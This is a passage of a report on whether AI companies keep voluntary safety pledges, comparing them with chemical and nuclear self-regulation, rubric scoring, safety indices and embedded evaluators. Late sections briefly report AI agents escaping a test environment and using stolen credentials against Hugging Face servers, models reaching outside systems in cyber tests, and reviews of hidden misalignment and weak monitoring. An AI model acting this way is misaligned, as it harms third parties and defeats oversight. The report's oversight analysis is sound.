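Rivals have adopted the same kind of document. Wildeford reports in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 all issued safety frameworks around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, and that Google DeepMind updated its own. But the summit was also the deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul, so it is hard to tell whether they were copying each other or meeting the deadline. Publishing a policy also costs a company far less than holding back a finished model,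 so a race to the top could lead companies to publish policies without leading them to hold back models. Companies may also copy each other's retreats from their pledges, and Zhu found many such retreats.

### Policies that exist on paper

A company can also adopt a policy and carry on as before. Sociologists call this decoupling and trace the idea to a 1977 article by John Meyer and Brian Rowan. Organisations adopt formal rules partly because others expect them to, and they can win approval this way without changing anyone's daily work. For example, a company might set up a safety committee and publish its terms of reference but never let it delay a product.

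King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), applied the idea to chemical companies. They point out that decoupling can come from naivety as well as deception, and that a shared standard can act as a "smoke screen". Once every company has signed the same code, outsiders find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones. The code then attracts companies with something to hide, and existing members have less reason to make an effort.

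Decoupling is harder to detect than a broken promise, because the pledge's text stays the same and the company can point to real documents and staff. IBM's response to the Seoul commitments looks like a mild case, since it summarized governance practices the company already had. The best evidence on how common decoupling is comes from industries whose results outsiders can measure.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

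In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and most people did not distinguish between companies. The US trade association responded in 1989 by adopting Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

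The codes required companies to follow certain practices but set no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI safety frameworks work in much the same way.

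King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the reports on toxic chemical releases that US factories had to file with the government, covering 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business.

In 1990 the members of Responsible Care were larger and better known than other chemical companies, but also dirtier for their size and sector. After that they improved slightly more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 a year on a scale where yearly changes typically varied by about 0.4. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme had made things worse, but more confident that it had not helped.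 The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years studied, so a member could have cited its falling emissions as proof that the programme worked, and only the comparison with non-members showed otherwise.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later studied Responsible Care over a longer period, from 1988 to 2001, with methods meant to separate the effect of joining from the kind of company that joins. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, covered 3,278 plants and found that those whose owners had joined polluted 15.9% more than comparable plants. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that joining cut accidents by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. Matching members with similar non-members gave a smaller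 reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

The likely reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If the same holds for AI, pledges should work better against failures that immediately embarrass a company than against harms that fall on strangers or come years later.

The industry tightened the programme after this criticism. An industry representative said in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modern management system and a security programme with outside verification had replaced the old codes. From 2005 the programme required every member to obtain third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* that certification had no detectable effect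 on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) also found no detectable effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Studies like these can miss a small effect, but they give reason to doubt that outside audits alone will make AI pledges effective.

Andrew King was more favourable to the reformed programme. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* he wrote that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste, and that the programme had raised the industry's share prices by calming public concern. Barnett and King likewise found that it lessened spillovers from members to the rest of the industry, a benefit to companies whether or not pollution fell.

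### Nuclear operators and their institute

The best-known favourable case of industry self-regulation is American nuclear power. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 threatened every US nuclear operator, and that December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police themselves. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill later studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling.

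At that time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. A team of about 20 spent five to six weeks on each inspection, including two weeks at the site. About a third of the team were INPO's own staff, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and a third came from other utilities for that inspection only. INPO then graded each site from 1 to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and revealed every grade. An executive whose site scored 4 had to explain why at the meeting, and a 5 meant a shutdown.

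Utilities faced penalties beyond embarrassment. Their joint insurer charged more for sites with poor grades, and a utility that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance. INPO also reported serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, which could close a plant. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, inspectors reported staff sleeping on the job and other failings. The NRC ordered a shutdown, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

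The industry's record improved a great deal. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), a typical plant in the early 1980s ran at 63% of capacity and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant ran at over 91% and most had none, while radiation doses and accident rates among staff had fallen to a seventh of their earlier level. These are INPO's own figures, and it is unclear how much INPO contributed, because every US operator joined, leaving no non-members to compare, and the NRC regulated the same plants throughout. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has criticised some inspections as too lenient and questioned whether an institute funded by the industry can be impartial. INPO keeps the grades secret, so the public cannot judge.

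In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), James Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes the institute's success to a shared crisis, the involvement of chief executives, compulsory membership, and its refusal to advocate for the industry. He writes that other industries would find it hard to copy because utilities were mostly regional and competed little, used nearly identical technology, and had no trade secrets to protect. In terms of the game, they gained little by cheating and faced a large penalty if they did. Good operation also paid for itself, since INPO puts the cost of recovering from one simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million.

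INPO now faces the problem of the third company. Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear start-ups are balking at joining. Only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later, and INPO says it is in contact with most of the leading newcomers. The NRC's chair has defended plans for fewer inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture, which INPO did much to build.

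### How far the comparison holds for AI

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes civil nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, because both could cause a catastrophe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers are studying nuclear and aviation regulators as possible blueprints for AI. The industries share some features: only a few companies work at the frontier, those companies know more about their technology than most officials do, and an accident at one could bring strict rules for all. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues that industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies set up, could play a useful part, as their counterparts in aviation and nuclear power have.

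Competition is the biggest difference. AI companies compete for the same customers, and their methods are among their most valuable secrets. A third of an INPO inspection team came from other operators, but OpenAI is unlikely to let Google's engineers inspect an unreleased model, so AI inspectors will mostly have to come from governments or independent organisations. AI companies that tried to punish each other directly could also violate antitrust law, which King and Lenox cite as one reason the chemical association's board had so little power.

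AI companies also face few of the penalties that back INPO. US nuclear operators need a government licence and insurance. AI companies need no comparable licence to train a model, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies, according to Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance. That may change if insurers learn to price these risks and customers demand cover. Voluntary schemes have a poor record when the government steps back. The Deepwater Horizon commission cites a scheme that let large investment banks assess their own risks from 2004. The head of the US financial regulator ended it in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

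AI companies will probably keep some promises more readily than others. Testing a model for errors, like running a reactor well, improves the product, and publishing a framework takes little effort. Holding back a finished model or refusing a large customer brings no comparable benefit, and companies lose more by doing so as rivals catch up. Economic models and the older industries both suggest that companies will abandon promises to do either of these first, unless somebody makes them lose more than they gain by it.

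Researchers will find this hard to test. The law made every large plant report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined Responsible Care, and King and Lenox could show that the program wasn't working only because of those reports. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. No similar record exists of the harm that each AI company's models do, so most comparisons of AI companies start from what the companies choose to publish.

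## Scoring companies on what they publish

To compare how well AI companies keep their promises, researchers usually write a rubric, a list of questions with rules for what counts as a good answer. They then look for the answers in the companies' published documents. Wang and colleagues used a six-step method to do this for the eight White House commitments and the 16 companies that had signed them by July 2024.

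1. *Split the pledge into questions.* They took 30 excerpts from the text of the commitments, between two and seven from each, and turned every excerpt into a yes-or-no indicator.
2. *Decide what earns the point.* They wrote a criterion for each indicator, and revised the criteria when scorers disagreed.
3. *Choose one product per company.* This was the company's flagship at the end of 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
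4. *Collect the evidence.* They counted only what a company had itself chosen to publish by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. An AI search tool suggested links, which the researchers read themselves.
5. *Score everything twice.* Two of them scored every company on every indicator separately, and the whole team then settled their disagreements by discussion.
6. *Add up the points.* Every indicator counts equally towards a company's total. Seven of the 30 concern public reporting and only three concern the security of model weights, so a company that writes thorough reports can score well while saying almost nothing about security.

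### One clause and its scores

One clause of the White House text calls for companies to set up a "robust insider threat detection program" to notice when their own staff try to steal or misuse something. The program should match the protection that companies give their most valuable trade secrets. Wang and colleagues' criterion is looser, giving a company the point if it runs such a program "in relation to their models or AI services". The criterion omits the word "robust", presumably because outsiders can't judge how robust a program is.

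Anthropic earned the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions an insider risk program among its security measures. Salesforce sells insider threat detection to other businesses, but scored zero because the researchers found no clear sign that it protects its own AI systems this way. Amazon scored zero because they found nothing specific to its Nova models. OpenAI also scored zero. The reference beside its score is an article titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", but press reports did not count as evidence. Palantir got the point by default because the researchers did not think it developed frontier models. The other 11 companies scored zero.

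Anthropic therefore got its point for a sentence in a policy document. The sentence is reasonable evidence that the program exists, but not that it would catch a thief. OpenAI's zero is even weaker evidence that it has no program.

### What the White House scores show

The average score was 52% in Wang and colleagues' published abstract and 53% in another version of the paper. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, while the other companies had signed at least 15 months before.

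The companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments suited the first group's existing practices better. If that plausible explanation is right, a high score would be weak evidence that signing changed anything. Inflection scored only 37%, even though it was in the first group.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. These figures match a score of zero for Palantir, which may have no model weights to protect. The paper's detailed tables instead give Palantir all three security points by default, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but the 92% average includes full marks for companies whose models make neither. The eight companies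 whose models make audio or images averaged 84%.

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not that the company had done nothing, since most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any. Companies have the best excuse for saying little about security, since a detailed account of their defences could help someone get past them. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably say more without much risk. Their argument is strongest for simple facts, such as whether a company has an insider threat program.

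Taking companies at their word has problems too. Eight signatories published accounts of what they had done, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of these accounts. Meta counted its public documents as sharing information with governments and other companies, but the researchers gave credit only for information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce counted a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws, without specifying that the scheme covered its AI systems. The researchers preferred Anthropic's web page, which lists each commitment next to what the company says it has done about it. They recommend that companies publish such a report about six months after making a pledge.

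### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to score, because the companies had promised to publish a specific document by a specific date. METR's lists from March 2025, just after the deadline, give this result for the 16 original signatories:

| What the company had published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI |
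| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Ten of the 16 original companies had done roughly what they promised. Two of the four that joined later, 01.AI and MiniMax, had not published a framework.

xAI is the hardest of the ten to place. What it published in February 2025 was a draft that applied only to future models. It said that a revised version would follow within three months, missed that date, and published a finished framework in August. A generous scorer would say that xAI met the deadline, but a draft that leaves out every model the company is already offering does not do much to keep the promise.

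According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), two companies at the bottom of the table, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no published framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. The institute's reviewers gave companies without a framework some credit for having signed "relevant safety commitments". That credit is odd for these two, because they had committed in Seoul to publish a framework.

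### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies about twice a year. In July 2026, it graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. "Existential safety" means a company's plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside reviewers, mostly professors of computer science or governance experts, read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade for each area they covered. The institute then averaged the grades.

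| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Grade for safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

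The scores are more useful than the letters. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02, and the institute calls OpenAI's grade a C+ in one place. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the same letter, although their scores are further apart than those of Alibaba Cloud, which passed, and xAI, which failed.

The reviewers could also weigh the indicators within an area as they liked, so two reviewers who agreed on every fact could give grades more than a whole letter apart. Suppose a company would earn an A (4.0) on half of the indicators in an area and a D (1.0) on the other half. A reviewer who gives the first half 70% of the weight would score the company 3.1, a B. A reviewer who gives the first half 30% would score it 1.9, a C-.

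The institute wanted its experts to use their judgement, which is reasonable when some indicators matter much more than others. But it keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewers agreed. Wang and colleagues published their agreement rate and a reason for each of their 480 scores.

Small changes between editions mean little for similar reasons. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but the institute had since added a reviewer and two indicators, one on military use and one on serious incidents.

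The index and the White House study also treat missing information differently. The Future of Life Institute left out spending on securing model weights because companies rarely disclose it, while Wang and colleagues gave zeros for missing evidence on the same subject. Leaving the subject out is fairer to a company that has good security but doesn't disclose it, though it also means that a company with poor security loses no points.

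### Where the finding of retreat comes from

The index's most widely reported finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. This finding came from reviewers' comments on the companies' safety frameworks, not from the grades. The reviewers were concerned that the companies promised less in newer versions than in older ones.

The Future of Life Institute's detailed findings attribute the criticism of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to one reviewer. They also attribute to one reviewer the judgement that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the index's opening summary presents this as the view of "reviewers", and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* attributed it to the panel.

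This matters less than it might, because the finding concerns published documents that anyone can compare. Zhu's count of changes to the frameworks also supports it. The claim about Anthropic's influence is weaker. OpenAI added its clause on rivals' behaviour in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, so Anthropic cannot have started the trend, though it may have made it easier for others to continue.

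The panel that criticised Anthropic's retreat still gave its safety framework the best grade, a B-. The reviewers graded the frameworks on their detail, thresholds and oversight, so the grade does not show whether a company keeps its promises.

### Does it matter that the institute campaigns?

The Future of Life Institute's home page carries the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and lists the index next to its campaigns. Axios noted that the institute has long argued for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that its panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share its concerns.

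The institute's views also affect some of the indicators. One of the ten on information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company that is very open about its products but disagrees with such a ban would get no credit on that indicator.

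The ranking does not seem to depend much on these views. Wang and colleagues, who scored different promises with different evidence, also placed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead of Meta. But whether the best company deserves a C+ or an A depends on how much safety the reviewers think is enough, and people who worry less about losing control of AI would have graded more generously.

### What the companies said

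Five of the nine companies answered the survey. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that earlier editions had drawn little interest and that the higher participation "shows that they care". Companies may also have noticed that those that don't answer get lower grades. All five that answered ranked above the four that did not, although careful companies may be more willing to answer.

Mistral, which came last, objected that the index does not suit how it develops models, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. Mistral publishes its model weights, so customers can download, modify and run its models themselves. It told Axios that the index penalises this approach, because customers decide which safety controls they need. Tegmark said the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting a reply.

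Mistral has a point about some of the indicators, because a company that gives a model away cannot monitor how people use it or publish the standing instructions that each customer writes for it. But Mistral can test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it and publish its rules for doing so. It has more reason to do this than a company that keeps its models on its own servers, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Meta, which has also published model weights, had a framework ready by the Seoul deadline.

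Mistral also argued that it is risky to let a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone, and that open models provide a check on them. This is a serious argument, because researchers can study a downloaded model in ways that its developer cannot block. But they learn much less about how the company built it, which a separate index run from Stanford University covers.

### The transparency index

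*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from their training data to their models' economic effects. It was the third annual edition and still the latest when the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on it in October 2026. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Mistral was also in the bottom group after losing 37 points in a year, more than two-thirds of its previous score.

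Publishing weights was a poor guide to openness in general. Among companies that publish them, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while the much more influential DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses took the top three places, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advised caution in comparing the scores because the criteria had changed. The researchers had also added companies that scored poorly, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. They had to gather the information themselves for six companies, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher.

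But part of the fall is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell 29 points and OpenAI's 14, while Anthropic's fell 5 and Amazon's 2. Changes in the indicators alone probably wouldn't produce such different results for companies in the same business.

Scores also rose in 2024 partly because the researchers asked companies to submit reports for the first time. Each company they had scored before disclosed new information, on an average of about 17 indicators. Many of the gaps in 2023 had existed because nobody had asked for the information. Wang and colleagues relied on documents that companies had already published, so some of their zeros probably have the same explanation.

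Kevin Klyman, who worked on both studies, joined Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues say that they finalised the 2025 scores before then, and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

### Disclosure and conduct

IBM's results show how much a company's score depends on the rubric. IBM came first by a wide margin in the transparency index, scored an average 53% on the White House commitments, and published no safety framework that METR would count. These results can all be correct, because IBM is very open about how it builds its models but did not publish the particular document it had promised.

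Outsiders may be unable to interpret a company's test results even if it publishes all of them. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability or safe behaviour the test is meant to measure. Outsiders usually cannot repeat the tests either, because companies publish too little about their methods. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation given the stakes.

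Rubrics can also discourage candour. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model finished only "after some period of broad internal use", and the institute's reviewers criticised it for this, with good reason. None of the other eight companies disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, so the reviewers could not criticise them for the same thing.

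## What outside inspectors and employees have reported from inside

Companies keep private much of the evidence about their pledges, including unreleased models, internal messages and records of what their models did in tests. Employees see this material every day, and a few outside inspectors now see some of it.

Preparing for an outside inspector can turn up things a company has missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to outsiders' computer systems three times during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test records for such cases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff collecting material in August for METR, an outside evaluator, noticed that the search had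 missed some records, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes regular risk reports under its revised Responsible Scaling Policy. The August 2026 edition includes a section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably lack strong abilities to cause harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

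In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on its training of models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

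This is a weak endorsement of Anthropic's precautions. A model that can't do much damage is fairly safe whatever its aims, but that reassurance weakens as models improve. Anthropic also left some examples out of the published report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had less access for this review than its later agreement with Anthropic allowed. It worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could redact or veto the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks. The criticism is more credible because METR published it under those terms. But if Anthropic had used its veto, the public might never have heard of the review.

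METR had much better access for another investigation, published on November 5, in which it analysed internal data and interviewed employees over about 11 weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. METR could include three recent unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. This affected the result, because someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed, as Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

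The same investigation let METR, an outside organization, use private data to check one of Anthropic's thresholds. The Seoul commitments left open who should do such checks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

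However, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them. Zvi says the redactions covered the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, which bears directly on how soon the danger could grow.

In May 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it found fault with the company's evidence. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's size and questions, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because its own tests, and the absence of any public reports of the model automating a field, supported the conclusion.

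### Who sets the inspectors' terms

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised evaluators "employee-like access". An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with employee-like access to a company's staff, systems or documents.

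The companies were less generous in negotiations. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on October 5. The companies worried that assessors might pass trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not approve whole reports. By October 8, Anthropic had reportedly softened its position.

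The two arrangements that followed differ considerably. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives most of Anthropic's terms. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's announcement and the fuller terms published by Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's assessors.

| Question | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
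| Who are the assessors? | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Who chose them? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What do they examine? | Risks, incidents and company practices | A separate agreed topic for each organisation |
| What may they see? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, data, code and records for each topic, but not internal Slack messages |
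| Which staff may they talk to? | Anthropic encourages staff to treat them like colleagues who work on risk | Mainly people OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Who can redact? | Anthropic, within narrow categories | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| Who can stop or delay a report? | Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings | OpenAI can ask for a delay |

METR can say publicly that Anthropic has redacted too much, as long as it does not reveal what the company removed. Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Readers who learn that something is missing can trust the rest less, but they still can't judge whether a particular redaction was justified.

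Anthropic gives its other evaluators weaker rights. Those on its lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is on that tier while it reviews the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. METR's right to publish is therefore little evidence of what other inspectors could report if they found something damaging. Even METR does not routinely see the design of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors.

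OpenAI's assessors have shorter and narrower assignments. Apollo has a team of six for four months to test whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce has six weeks to evaluate the company's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey.

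The most important gap for pledges is that none of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, as Zvi notes. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists such checks among the purposes of embedded evaluation. METR can report on Anthropic's practices, so it is at least in a position to say if the company has broken a promise.

Critics said that OpenAI had retreated from Altman's pledge to give assessors employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, asked people to imagine being an employee without Slack who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. OpenAI responded in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships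 with assessors, and that they may ask to speak to other staff. OpenAI has not yet provided the access Altman promised, but it is too early to call this a breach because the company describes the agreements as a first phase.

Both arrangements depend on the companies' goodwill. An insurer and a government regulator backed the nuclear industry's inspectors, whereas an AI company can choose its inspector, limit the assignment and decline to renew it. The inspector's main leverage is to say publicly that the company refused something. This puts pressure on companies that have advertised their openness, but it works less well if the inspector needs to be invited back.

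### Who pays the inspectors

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models. In September, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic, by contrast with METR's funders, will fund Accenture's evaluations directly, and that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code.

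Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government money would be better, but says that neither source exists yet. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among an evaluator's requirements and says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Accenture's position seems to conflict with the spirit of that requirement. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the company they examine, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

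Accenture is large enough that it could probably afford to lose Anthropic's fees, but it would lose more if a harsh report damaged the wider partnership. Nothing suggests that it has softened a finding, but a favourable report from Accenture would be weaker evidence than the same report from METR.

### What employees may say

Employees can see what a company is doing without special permission, but they take a greater personal risk than outside inspectors when they talk about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company. The following month, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit papers included non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from criticising a former employer. Departing employees who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed by the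 equity provision, and OpenAI released most former staff from the agreements.

A non-disparagement agreement can make a pledge look better kept than it is, because the people best placed to report a breach stay silent and outsiders may not know why. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously, and that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed.

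In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies it then graded to have published its full whistleblowing policy, which sets out how staff can report wrongdoing and how the company will protect them. It also found that OpenAI had published the policy after the reports about its exit agreements. A written policy does not ensure that staff will be heard in a particular inquiry. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that the investigation before Altman's return to OpenAI's board in March 2024 gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew. The law also protects some whistleblowers, but many safety concerns involve conduct that is legal.

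Some employees speak only after they leave. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in October 2026. Zvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes him as saying that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that new rules would not be enough without a change of culture. Robinson knew both the published reports and the work behind them, so his judgement deserves weight. But people who resign in protest are not a fair sample of the staff, and a judgement about culture is harder to check than a claim that the company skipped a particular test.

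### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research work in its offices for six days to investigate, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. METR published its report in late August. In October OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, who had been its main technical contact for the investigators, and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

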